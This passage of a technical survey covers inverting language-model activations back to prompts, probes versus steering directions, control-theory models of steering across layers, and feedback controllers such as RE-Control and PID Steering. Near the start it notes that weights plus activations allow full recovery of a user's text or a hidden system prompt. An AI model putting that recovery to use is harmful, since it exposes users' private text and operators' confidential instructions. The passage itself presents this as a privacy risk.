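Someone who runs the model can observe much more than its text. If we treat layers as time steps, the text supplies the starting state and the activations at a later layer are the output. The text can be recovered in principle if the map from texts to activations is *injective*, meaning no two texts produce the same activations.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, no two different prompts within a transformer's context length give the same final-layer vector at the last position. The theorem covers transformers built from smooth functions, with randomly initialized weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps.

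The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is *analytic*, as polynomials are, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights make the last position copy a token in which the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two vectors equal. This remains true after training, because a gradient step cannot map a region that has volume to one that has none. There are only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

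Exceptions are easy to build, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the first layer). Rounding the weights coarsely also violates the assumptions. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in trained models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma3-1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, with no collisions. They found none in coarsely rounded models either.

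The algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the model's activations, one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidates until one reproduces it. It then keeps that token and does the same at the second position, and so on. For ten tokens and Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 320,000 trials, although there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts. The algorithm uses a gradient to choose which candidates to try first, so in practice it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, in 28 seconds each on average.

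Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts and also recovered every one. Their own method searches among continuous vectors and picks a token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of prompts at first and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. The method thus missed prompts mainly because its search failed.

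Both methods need the weights and the activations at every position. The theorem applies even when only the last position's activation is known, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that single vector to future work. With noise, SIPIT is certain to work only if the error in each activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. A steered activation may not match any prompt.

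The result matters for privacy because anyone who stores a user's activations in effect stores the user's text. It also means that someone with the weights and activations can fully recover a system prompt, even if it is hidden from a reader of the replies.

The result is much less useful for understanding a model, however. An operator who recovers the question "Is 7,919 a prime number?" has learned what the user typed, but not whether the model has worked out the answer or will give it. Injectivity already holds for random weights, so it cannot be evidence of anything the model has learned. It also doesn't make activations easy to interpret, since good encryption is injective too and encrypted messages are hard to interpret. Understanding the model depends on whether a *simple* function of the activations gives the property of interest.

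### Features a robot's controller can read

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) builds this restriction into its definitions. Vision-language-action models take camera images, a written instruction and often sensor readings as input, and output robot movements. A *feature* is any measurable property of the resulting behaviour, such as the height of the gripper or which object the robot picks up.

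A feature is *feature-observable* at a layer if a single map from an allowed class computes the feature's value from that layer's activations for every input. It is *feature-controllable* to a target set at that layer if a single map from another allowed class can modify the activations so that the feature ends up in the target set for every input.

Observability and controllability depend mostly on which observers and controllers the definitions allow. If the observer could be any map, injectivity would make every property of a text model's prompt observable. An unrestricted controller could overwrite the activations with ones that produce the desired movement, which is the same loophole as in activation steering. Buurmeijer and colleagues allow only linear observers, and only controllers that add one vector to the activations at every position.

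Their observer is a *linear probe*. It averages the activations over all positions to get a vector x and predicts the feature as W·x + b, with W and b fitted to labelled examples. The controller does nothing if the prediction already lies in the target interval. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector that moves the prediction to the nearest end of the interval, which is

u = (end of interval − prediction) · W / ‖W‖².

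Suppose W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), so the prediction is 10, and the target interval runs from 0 to 5. The formula gives u = −5 · (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The new vector is (1.4, 0.2), and its prediction is exactly 5. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) developed this kind of controller for language models in *LiSeCo*. The guarantee covers the probe's prediction, and extending it to the text requires strict further assumptions.

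In four robot models, the probes accounted for 81% to 100% of the variation in the gripper's position, but they predicted the upcoming movements less well. Buurmeijer and colleagues then steered one of the models, π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot. The table shows how often the steering produced the behavior they wanted. "Value vectors" is an earlier steering method that overwrites activations without using a probe.

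| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Prompting | Value vectors | Probe and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold a wine bottle at the base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| hold a mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 50 runs, so even 50 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Buurmeijer and colleagues state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. In another task, which required keeping a carried object above or below a given height, limiting the motor commands directly also worked well and needed no access to activations.

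These results support using a probe to steer, but the method has limits. In the mug runs, the robot took the mug by the rim 26% of the time, even though the controller guarantees that the probe's prediction is in the target range.

### Reading a feature and changing it

In classical control theory, being able to read a system's state does not imply being able to change it. For example, a cart with a position sensor and no engine is observable but not controllable. Similarly, a probe may predict a behaviour from a direction in a model's activations, but adding that direction to the activations may not change the behaviour.

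A two-coordinate example shows how the best direction for reading a property can fail to steer the output. Let the first coordinate be c + n, where c is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is noise that averages zero. Let the second coordinate be n alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves c. Suppose the later layers use only the *sum* of the two coordinates. A push along the probe's direction (1, −1) raises the probe's reading by 2 but leaves the sum, and hence the output, unchanged. A push along (1, 0), the difference between the average true and average false activation, changes the output. But (1, 0) is a worse probe, because its reading still contains the noise.

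Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the best probe and this difference of averages. They used three models of 8 to 12 billion weights and compared the directions at the same side effect on unrelated text. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time (a measure called AUROC, where guessing gives 50%), while the difference of averages did so 60% to 89% of the time. For truthfulness, however, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered better than either. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

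Steering with a direction that detects a property can even have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented from real names perfectly. But when they added the difference between the average activations for the two groups, the model refused less often and made up more answers. For output format, by contrast, a single direction both detected whether the model would wrap its data in code markers and, when added, removed the markers in every test. The angle between a detecting and a controlling direction did not predict which behaviours one can steer, so it seems necessary to test each intervention directly.

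In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. The model's answers identified 65 of these (45%), while a probe on its activations distinguished urgent from non-urgent cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The most successful steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Steering with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, corrected none of the missed cases.

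The 98% and the 45% measure different things, although Basu and colleagues describe the difference between them as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. The data may also have raised the probe's score. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were urgent, compared with 6% of the real patient messages in the other half. A probe that recognized only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 83%. A probe that cannot correct the model could still be useful as an alarm that sends the case to a doctor.

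A high probe score can also reflect information that the model never uses. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on six Pythia models at eight points in training. The AUROC was at least 99% by step 1,000 of 143,000, but in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect of steering along the probe's direction was indistinguishable from that of steering along random directions. Xun only tested adding one direction at one layer, so other interventions might have worked. Injectivity makes the probes' early success less surprising, because even an untrained network carries the whole prompt.

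Other experiments give mixed results on whether directions that reveal information about a model's internal state can also be used to steer it. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions reliably changed the model's predictions, especially in the middle layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were informative in two models that handle both images and text, but steering worked in only one of them, Chameleon-7B. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on choosing between conflicting instructions. A direction chosen for how well it separated the cases scored 0.156 as a steering vector, compared with 0.530 for another direction.

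Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. For a small push v, they write the change in a concept's probability as a product of three factors:

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv).

Here J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores, and r is 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is large if the push changes the output at all. *Responsiveness* is small if the concept's tokens are very improbable in the current text. *Alignment* is positive if the push favours those tokens and negative if it works against them.

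They tested the formula with 50 concepts in four models. Low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make the concept less likely. Part of the 95% reduction arises because they measured the effect as a gain in probability. Raising a concept's log-odds by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points if its probability is 50%, but only 0.1 if it is 1%. The more informative finding is that all three factors depend on the text, so the same vector can promote a concept in one sentence and suppress it in another. This makes feature-controllability, which requires one controller to work for every input, hard to achieve with a fixed vector.

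Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. The probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%, while their steering score rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. They often steered about as well as the plain difference of averages, so someone who only wants to steer may not need a probe.

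## Linear models of how a change passes through the layers

Every layer that a push on the activations passes through affects whether the push changes the output at all, which Shafran and Geva call its capacity. Their matrix J covers all these layers together. Splitting J into one matrix per layer gives a linear system much like the cart, with layers as time steps. One can then calculate where a push grows or shrinks, and at which layer steering needs the least energy.

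### The Jacobian as a local A matrix

Suppose we run the model on a text without steering and record the residual stream at every layer. If we then add a steering vector u(l) at each layer, a small deviation δ from this path follows

δ(l+1) ≈ A(l)·δ(l) + u(l).

Here A(l) is the layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output coordinate i per unit change in input coordinate j. The Jacobian depends on the text as well as the layer.

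For example, suppose a layer takes two coordinates, keeps the first unchanged, and adds the square of the first to the second. At the point (1, 0), the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 1). If we push the first coordinate by 0.1, the second rises by 0.21, and the Jacobian predicts 0.2. If we push it by 1, the second rises by 3, and the Jacobian predicts 2. The error is the square of the push. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the same rule for steering inside a transformer layer, where the neglected terms grow with the square of the change. The prediction also depends on the starting point. At (3, 0), the Jacobian's second row is (6, 1), so the predicted effect of the same push on the second coordinate is three times as large.

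The linear model fails for a different reason when the push is very large. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the last layer's vector as h + αv + R(α), where h is the activation at the steered layer, αv is the push and R(α) is the sum of all later updates. R stays bounded however large α becomes, because each layer rescales its input before using it. The language model also rescales the final vector before computing the token scores, so beyond some point a stronger push hardly changes the scores. For example, suppose we add α to the first coordinate of the vector (0, 1) and rescale the result to length 1. For α = 0.1, the first coordinate becomes 0.0995, almost exactly the 0.1 that the linear model predicts. For α = 10, it becomes 0.995, but the linear model predicts 10.

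### Predicting the effect of a push at each layer

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, asked whether a small linear model can predict how strongly a push at each layer affects the end result. The linear model's state is the vector at the last token of the prompt. They hold the vectors at all other positions fixed, which they call a frozen context. In GPT-2, this does not change the result of a push at the last position, because each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. However, the method does not cover steering at several positions at once or the push's effect on tokens generated later.

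The control input is one number per layer, which sets how strongly to push along a concept direction. This direction is the difference between two average vectors, for example those for toxic and harmless texts, scaled to length 1. The readout, or concept score, measures how far the final vector extends along the last layer's concept direction.

In GPT-2-large the vector has 1,280 coordinates, so each Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph reduce it to 32 directions per layer. The first is the concept direction, and the other 31 are directions into which the push spreads as it passes through the network. They find these by applying average Jacobians repeatedly, much as the rank test builds the columns B, AB and A²B. The predicted *gain* of layer k, meaning the change in the final score per unit of push, is then

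g(k) = C·A(L−1)···A(k+1)·A(k)·v(k),

where v(k) is the concept direction, C is the readout, L is the number of layers, and all the matrices are the reduced ones.

To check the predictions, they added and subtracted 0.1 times the concept direction before each layer of the full model and divided the difference in the score by 0.2. They used ten tasks, including sentiment, irony and hate speech, and measured the gains on prompts that they hadn't used to build the linear model. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured gains.

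| Model | Spearman (order of the layers) | Pearson (shape of the gain curve) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The result for GPT-2-large is impressive, but part of it follows from the definitions. A gain is a derivative, so the full Jacobians would predict the effect of a tiny push almost perfectly in any smooth network. The experiment tests whether 32 directions are enough and whether gains averaged over some prompts hold for other prompts. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a linear model that predicted exactly twice every true gain would still have a correlation of 1. On some tasks the gain rises almost steadily with depth, so the rule "later layers have more effect" would rank the layers nearly as well. Tasks whose gain curves have a plateau or a peak in the middle are a harder test.

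The title's claim that linear models fit better as language models grow is based on three sizes of one model family from 2019. Most of the improvement came between the second and third sizes, and it varied across tasks. The experiments left out GPT-2-XL, the largest model in the family. Nettasinghe and Joseph limit their finding to the models they tested. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, found that local linear models also approximate the layers of newer language models well, and used them to design linear-quadratic feedback controllers. This supports the method but doesn't show that the fit improves with size.

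### The cheapest way to spread a push

In a linear model, the effects of pushes at different layers add up. If h lists the gains and u the strengths of the pushes, the score changes by h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … . Among all schedules that produce a desired change Δy, the one with the least energy makes each push proportional to its layer's gain:

u = Δy·h / ‖h‖², with energy Δy² / ‖h‖².

The number ‖h‖² is the controllability Gramian of this single output, so the formula is a special case of the price xᵀW⁻¹x.

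Suppose three layers have gains of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and we want to raise the score by 0.46. Then ‖h‖² is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.46, and the best pushes happen to equal the gains.

| Schedule | Pushes | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| optimal | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.46 |
| last layer only | 0, 0, 0.77 | 0.59 |
| equal in all layers | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 | 0.63 |
| first layer only | 4.6, 0, 0 | 21.16 |

Nettasinghe and Joseph computed the optimal proportions for GPT-2-large from the reduced model. They then strengthened the pushes in the full model until the score had risen by a set amount between 0.05 and 0.2. This schedule needed the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task. Equal pushes at every layer generally needed two to five times as much, and pushing only at the last layer often needed about ten times as much. In the linear model, the ratio of the energy for equal pushes to the energy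 for the optimal schedule is the average squared gain divided by the square of the average gain. If a quarter of the layers had equal gain and the rest had none, this ratio would be 4. The measured ratios therefore suggest that much of the gain is concentrated in a limited range of layers.

This energy is the same for a push of length 1 in every layer, even where the activations are much longer. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) instead scales each push to the average length of the vectors it changes. With this scaling, if the vectors at the third layer in the example are twice as long as those at the other two, steering only at the third layer takes 7% more energy than the optimum, rather than 28%.

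Saving energy also doesn't matter in itself. It would matter if smaller pushes did less damage to the rest of the text, but Nettasinghe and Joseph measured only the concept score. A change in an internal score need not produce the corresponding change in what the model writes, as the difference between the best probes and the best steering directions showed.

A more accurate Jacobian does not fix every steering failure either. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* steered a model's answers about images along directions computed from Jacobians averaged over 23 images. Computing the directions separately for each image strengthened the steering where it already worked, but did not make it work where it had failed.

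### Gramians of a whole network

The gains describe a single output. Engineers rank all the internal directions of a system by their *Hankel singular values*, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of W_c·W_o, where W_c is the controllability Gramian and W_o is the observability Gramian. A direction ranks high if inputs can easily excite it and it strongly affects the output.

Suppose that two coordinates do not interact. The first has a controllability of 4 and an observability of 0.01, and the second has 1 for both. Their Hankel singular values are √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and √(1 × 1) = 1. The second coordinate matters more to the output, although inputs move the first more easily. Engineers use balanced truncation to delete the directions with the smallest Hankel singular values, which leaves a simpler system that behaves almost the same.

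*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) applied this to ordinary feedforward networks. The state is the activations of all hidden neurons. B contains the derivatives of these activations with respect to the network's input, and C contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer. There is no A matrix, so the Gramians are BBᵀ and CᵀC. The input here is the data fed to the network, so a neuron is "controllable" if a change in the data would excite it. This does not directly measure the effect of adding a vector to the activations.

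Moon worked through two toy networks with four and six hidden neurons. In the first, which has one input and one output, the only nonzero Hankel singular value was 0.288. In the second, the larger of the two values fell from 0.198 to 0.060 when the input moved to a region where the neurons' response curves are flatter. The published weights give about 0.033 there, so the fall is steeper than reported. A network may thus respond readily to changes around one input value but hardly at all around another.

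Without an A matrix, however, the Hankel singular values are just the singular values of the product CB, so they add nothing to calculating CB directly. CB is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. In the first network, it is 0.689 · 0.464 − 0.438 · 0.073, or 0.288. One can measure it from the network's inputs and outputs without knowing anything about the hidden neurons.

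The observability scores are also misleading for early layers. C contains only direct effects on the output, so every neuron in the first hidden layer gets an observability of zero. But by the same published matrices, raising the first of these neurons by one unit would change the output by about 0.27 through the second layer. A model with one Jacobian per layer, such as Nettasinghe and Joseph's, avoids this mistake. Moon presents the method as an invitation to further work and did not test whether one can delete the low-ranking directions.

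### Mamba, where the equation is already linear

Mamba, with its hidden state of fixed size, is a closer match to the textbook system. At every token, each layer updates this state, h, as

h(k) = A(k)·h(k−1) + B(k)·x(k)

y(k) = C(k)·h(k).

Time is measured in tokens here, and x(k) is the layer's input at token k. The equation is linear without approximation, but Mamba computes the three matrices from the text. For a given text, the matrices are known and one can calculate a Gramian. If a user replaces a token, the matrices change along with the input, so the Gramian for the old text does not give the input energy needed to reach a state by writing a different text.

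Earlier state-space models have fixed matrices, so the classical theory applies exactly to each of their linear blocks. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) uses the Hankel singular values of such blocks to shrink them during training. Nosrati and colleagues describe variants of Mamba whose matrices have a form that guarantees controllability and observability, with reported gains in prediction and training efficiency. This guarantee applies to the hidden state and does not mean that a user can get the model to produce any desired text.

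In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari assign each token an *Influence Score*, which adds up the sizes of the token's effects on the output at its own position and at every later one. If the hidden state is a single number that halves at each step, and B and C are both 1, the tokens of a three-token text score 1.75 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), 1.5 and 1, in order. Because the score uses absolute values, two effects that would cancel out in the model still add up in the score.

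The experiments covered one Mamba model with 130 million weights and two with 2.8 billion, and varied the temperature, the type of prompt, the position of important information and the amount of noise in the text. The last third of the layers scored 6 to 11 times as high as the first third. This gap may reflect differences in scale as well as influence, because later parts of each layer can shrink a large output. The score reportedly grows logarithmically with model size, but the experiments included only two sizes.

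Mabrok and Zafari also advise users to put critical instructions at the end of a prompt, because prompts written that way had the highest average scores. But these averages cover all the tokens in differently worded prompts, so they do not show that the final tokens have more influence. In the same experiments, prompt tokens scored higher than the generated tokens after them, partly because the score adds up later effects. None of the six experiments tested whether changing a high-scoring token affects the model's output more than changing a low-scoring one.

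*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) uses a similar measure to choose which components of the hidden state to delete from Mamba2, a later version of Mamba. The method runs the model on sample texts and records how large each component becomes (controllability) and how strongly the model reads it out (observability). It then deletes the components for which the product of the two is smallest. In models with 130 million to 2.7 billion weights, removing half of the state raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only about 1 point. The 1.3-billion-weight model's perplexity was 13.17 before the deletion. Choosing components this way worked better than choosing them at random or by the size of their weights, and about as well as a gradient-based method that needs more computing resources.

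This is good evidence that the product identifies the parts of the state that matter for ordinary text, but weaker evidence about what somebody could make the model do. A component that stays near zero on Wikipedia articles may still respond to an unusual prompt, such as the gibberish found by prompt searches.

### The dispute over controlling the brain

Neuroscientists have argued about these tools since *Controllability of structural brain networks* (Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues, 2015) applied them to the human brain. Gu and colleagues divided the brain into 234 regions and built the matrix A from scans of the nerve fibres connecting them. Each input acted on one region. The largest eigenvalue of the Gramian was at least 1, while the smallest averaged 2.5 × 10⁻²³. Moving the state one unit along the eigenvector of an eigenvalue that small would take an energy of 4 × 10²². They concluded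 that a single region can in theory steer the whole brain into any state, but that this would be extremely hard in practice.

Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, repeated the analysis on four other datasets and found that the smallest eigenvalue was not reliably above zero in any of them. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so an eigenvalue of 10⁻²³ is indistinguishable from zero when another eigenvalue is 1. A matrix with such a wide range of eigenvalues is called *ill-conditioned*.

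Menara, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *On Structural Controllability of Symmetric (Brain) Networks*, answered with a proof that avoids the Gramian. The determinant of the controllability matrix is a polynomial in the connection strengths, so it is zero either for all strengths or only on a set with no volume. If a chain of connections visits every region once, the determinant is nonzero for some strengths, so a single region can control the network for almost all strengths. The proof that different prompts lead to different activations has the same form. Both proofs rule out exact failure for almost all parameter values but allow cases arbitrarily close to it.

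Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Controllability*, replied that only practical controllability matters, and they are right about steering. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, showed that adding inputs makes an ill-conditioned system controllable in practice, but increasing numerical precision generally does not. In Tu and colleagues' data, steering the whole brain required inputs to between 16% and 25% of the regions.

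For GPT-2-large, whether this problem arises depends on the target. One push per layer along a concept direction gives 36 inputs, while the final vector has 1,280 coordinates. In the linear model, these pushes can reach at most a 36-dimensional part of the state space, so the full state must fail the rank test. The concept score is a single number, as is its Gramian ‖h‖², which can therefore be small but not ill-conditioned. Ben Messaoud, Le Du and colleagues (2025) restricted the target in the same way in *Low-dimensional controllability of brain networks*, using scans of 6,134 people. The Gramians for single regions became numerically reliable once the target had no more than about five components. The problem would return for someone who wants to set dozens of concepts independently with a few steering directions.

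Suweis and colleagues also objected that large inputs push a system outside the range in which a linear model is valid. Gu and colleagues had defended their model by noting that engineers fly aircraft with controllers based on local linear models. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* cites evidence that nonlinear models describe brain scans only slightly better than linear ones. But a model that describes ordinary activity well may not predict the effects of an intervention well. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, compared linear and nonlinear control in networks of species and genes. Linear theory favoured inputs at nodes with few connections, while the nodes that could best restore the nonlinear system after a collapse had many.

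Researchers can check for such a reversal in a language model by running the full network with and without the push. Nettasinghe and Joseph did this, and the order of the layers stayed the same. Their robustness test only covered pushes up to length 0.5, so the order could still change at the strengths needed to visibly alter the text.

The results also depend on the chosen inputs, because a different set of toxic texts would give a different concept direction and therefore different gains. Fine-tuning changes the Jacobians, so the gains have to be measured again afterwards.

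Language-model researchers have done least to address the criticism that simpler measures could explain the results. Gu and colleagues' measure of how easily a region can steer the brain had a correlation of 0.91 with the total strength of the region's connections, a sum that requires no control theory. Tu and colleagues found the same relationship after rewiring the connections at random. *A Data‐Driven Closed‐Loop Control Approach to Drive Neural State Transitions* fits a model to recorded brain activity and reports a correlation of 0.93 between a region's size and the energy needed to steer through it. In GPT-2, the equivalent simple measures are a layer's depth and the length of its activations, and the equivalent of random rewiring is a network with untrained weights. Nettasinghe and Joseph report no comparison with any of these, so it remains unclear how much of the close fit in GPT-2-large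 is due to training.

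## Feedback controllers that steer activations

The least-energy schedules that Nettasinghe and Joseph computed for GPT-2-large set every control input before the model processes the prompt. Ordinary activation steering also sets its input in advance. It adds a fixed steering vector whatever the current activation is, which makes it open-loop control.

Suppose a concept score should be 5, and two texts have scores of 1 and 4 at the steered layer. Adding a fixed 2.5 to each is right on average, but it brings them to 3.5 and 6.5. A feedback rule measures each score before adding anything, then adds 4 to the first and 1 to the second, so both reach 5.

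Some simple methods already use feedback. Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along a unit vector r, which turns x into x − r(r·x). The amount it subtracts depends on x, so it is a feedback rule whose target for that component is zero. The probe-based controller that Buurmeijer and colleagues used on robots is another example.

### RE-Control and the predicted reward

In 2024, Lingkai Kong and colleagues introduced RE-Control, which measures time in tokens. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes where it acts. Let z be the vector that the model has computed for the current position just before its last linear map. RE-Control adds a vector u to it, and the model samples the next token with the probabilities

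softmax(W(z + u) + b),

where W and b turn a vector into token scores and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The controller chooses u using a *value function*, a small network that estimates from the model's current state whether the text is heading towards a good reply. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes a three-layer network trained on recorded generations, each with a final score from a separate reward model. While the model writes, the controller computes the gradient of the value function, the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and takes a few steps along it. If the predicted reward rises by 2 per unit of the first coordinate and falls by 1 per unit of the second, a step of size 0.1 gives u = (0.2, −0.1). The loop is closed because the controller computes a new gradient at every token from the model's actual state.

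However, no later layer or token uses the vector z + u, so the push can affect the rest of the text only through the next token the model picks. RE-Control therefore amounts to reweighting the next-token probabilities, with the model's internal state as a guide.

The value function also requires a lot of training data, which Kong and colleagues collected using 349,000 prompts. Skifstad and colleagues object to both this requirement and the extra optimization during generation. *Pref-CTRL* keeps the same loop but also trains the value function to score preferred replies above rejected ones. It reports consistent improvements over RE-Control with similar diversity and coherence, which suggests that the quality of the reward prediction limited the original method.

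### Three terms across the layers

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, by Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, treats layers as time steps and borrows the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in industry and robotics. The error r(k) is the average activation at layer k over training prompts with the desired property, minus the average over prompts without it. The steering vector at that layer is

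u(k) = P·r(k) + I·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + D·(r(k) − r(k−1)),

where P, I and D are fixed numbers called gains. The proportional term pushes against the present error. The integral term adds up the errors of all earlier layers, so even a small error produces a growing push if it persists. The derivative term responds to the change since the previous layer, and weakens the push when the error is already falling.

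Nguyen and colleagues approximate the average error by a linear equation. For a single coordinate and a layer that passes errors on unchanged, the equation is e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) + w. The disturbance w arises because the training prompts have different errors and the layer affects them differently. The table shows what happens if the error starts at 4, w is always 1, and the gains are P = 1, I = 0.25 and D = 0.2.

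| Terms used | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P and I | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.13 |
| P, I and D | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.28 |

The proportional term cancels the error it receives, but each layer adds a new disturbance, so an error of 1 remains. With the integral term, the error overshoots zero before the accumulated error settles at 4. The integral term then contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1, which cancels the disturbance.

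In the example, the derivative term increases this overshoot from 0.25 to 0.34, although it is meant to reduce it. It slows the initial fall of the error, which lets the accumulated sum grow larger. The increase contradicts the paper's theorem that the derivative term never increases the first overshoot. The proof compares the two controllers as if they reached the peak with the same error and sum, but the derivative term has changed both by then. The derivative term did reduce the overshoot in the paper's tests on a 150-layer network with random weights and on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

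The stability claim also has a gap, because its condition does not rule out growing errors. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer can multiply the size of an error, q the same maximum with proportional control on, and h the absolute value of the integral gain I. The paper states that proportional and integral control together are stable if q + Mh < 1, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded errors and the effect of the starting error dies out. For Gemma-2-9B-it with P = 1, it gives a stable range for I from −0.23 to 0.23. But a negative integral gain pushes in the wrong direction. With I = −0.1 and no disturbance, the example satisfies the condition, but its error eventually grows by about 9% per layer. A positive gain fails in the same way if the layers reverse the direction of the error.

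The mistake in the proof is a wrong sign in a characteristic polynomial. With the correct sign, the bound on the error grows from layer to layer instead of shrinking. The stability theorem for all three terms builds on this result, so the paper doesn't prove that theorem either. The condition ensures stability in the one-coordinate model when I is positive and the layers are identical and preserve the error's direction, so a version with stronger assumptions may hold.

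Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They applied PID Steering to Mean-AcT, an existing method that corresponds to the proportional term alone, and called the result PID-AcT. A classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's unsteered continuations as toxic, compared with 0.68% under Mean-AcT and 0.51% under PID-AcT. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The integral and derivative terms account for a small part of the reduction, and for Gemma the gain over Mean-AcT is smaller than the reported spread of ±0.21 points.

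The reduction was eightfold under the classifier, but the language-model judge's ratings fell only 4.6-fold for Gemma and 3.4-fold for Llama. The paper describes the reduction as eightfold under both. The side effects were mild. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 13.98 to 15.22 for Gemma and from 9.06 to 9.56 for Llama. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 points for Llama.

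### Whether PID Steering closes the loop

Skifstad and colleagues call PID Steering effectively open loop because it computes its control signals offline. The definition in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* largely supports this description. Every r(k) is a difference between averages over training prompts, so every control signal u(k) is fixed before the user enters a prompt. In the toxicity experiment, the model then adds the same vectors to its activations for every text.

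The method uses feedback while building the vectors. In the sequential version, which PID-AcT uses, the earlier vectors are already applied when the method measures the training activations at the next layer, so each vector corrects the error that the previous ones left. This resembles an operator who practises on an average cart with a working sensor, records the pushes and replays them on every other cart.

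The exception is PID Steering combined with directional ablation, which still uses a fixed direction but removes an amount that depends on the current activation.

A guarantee that the average error reaches zero does not limit the error on individual texts. Half of the texts may overshoot the target by 1 while the other half fall short of it by 1. PID Steering with fixed vectors cannot correct these errors because it does not measure the text it is steering.

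### Activation-LQR

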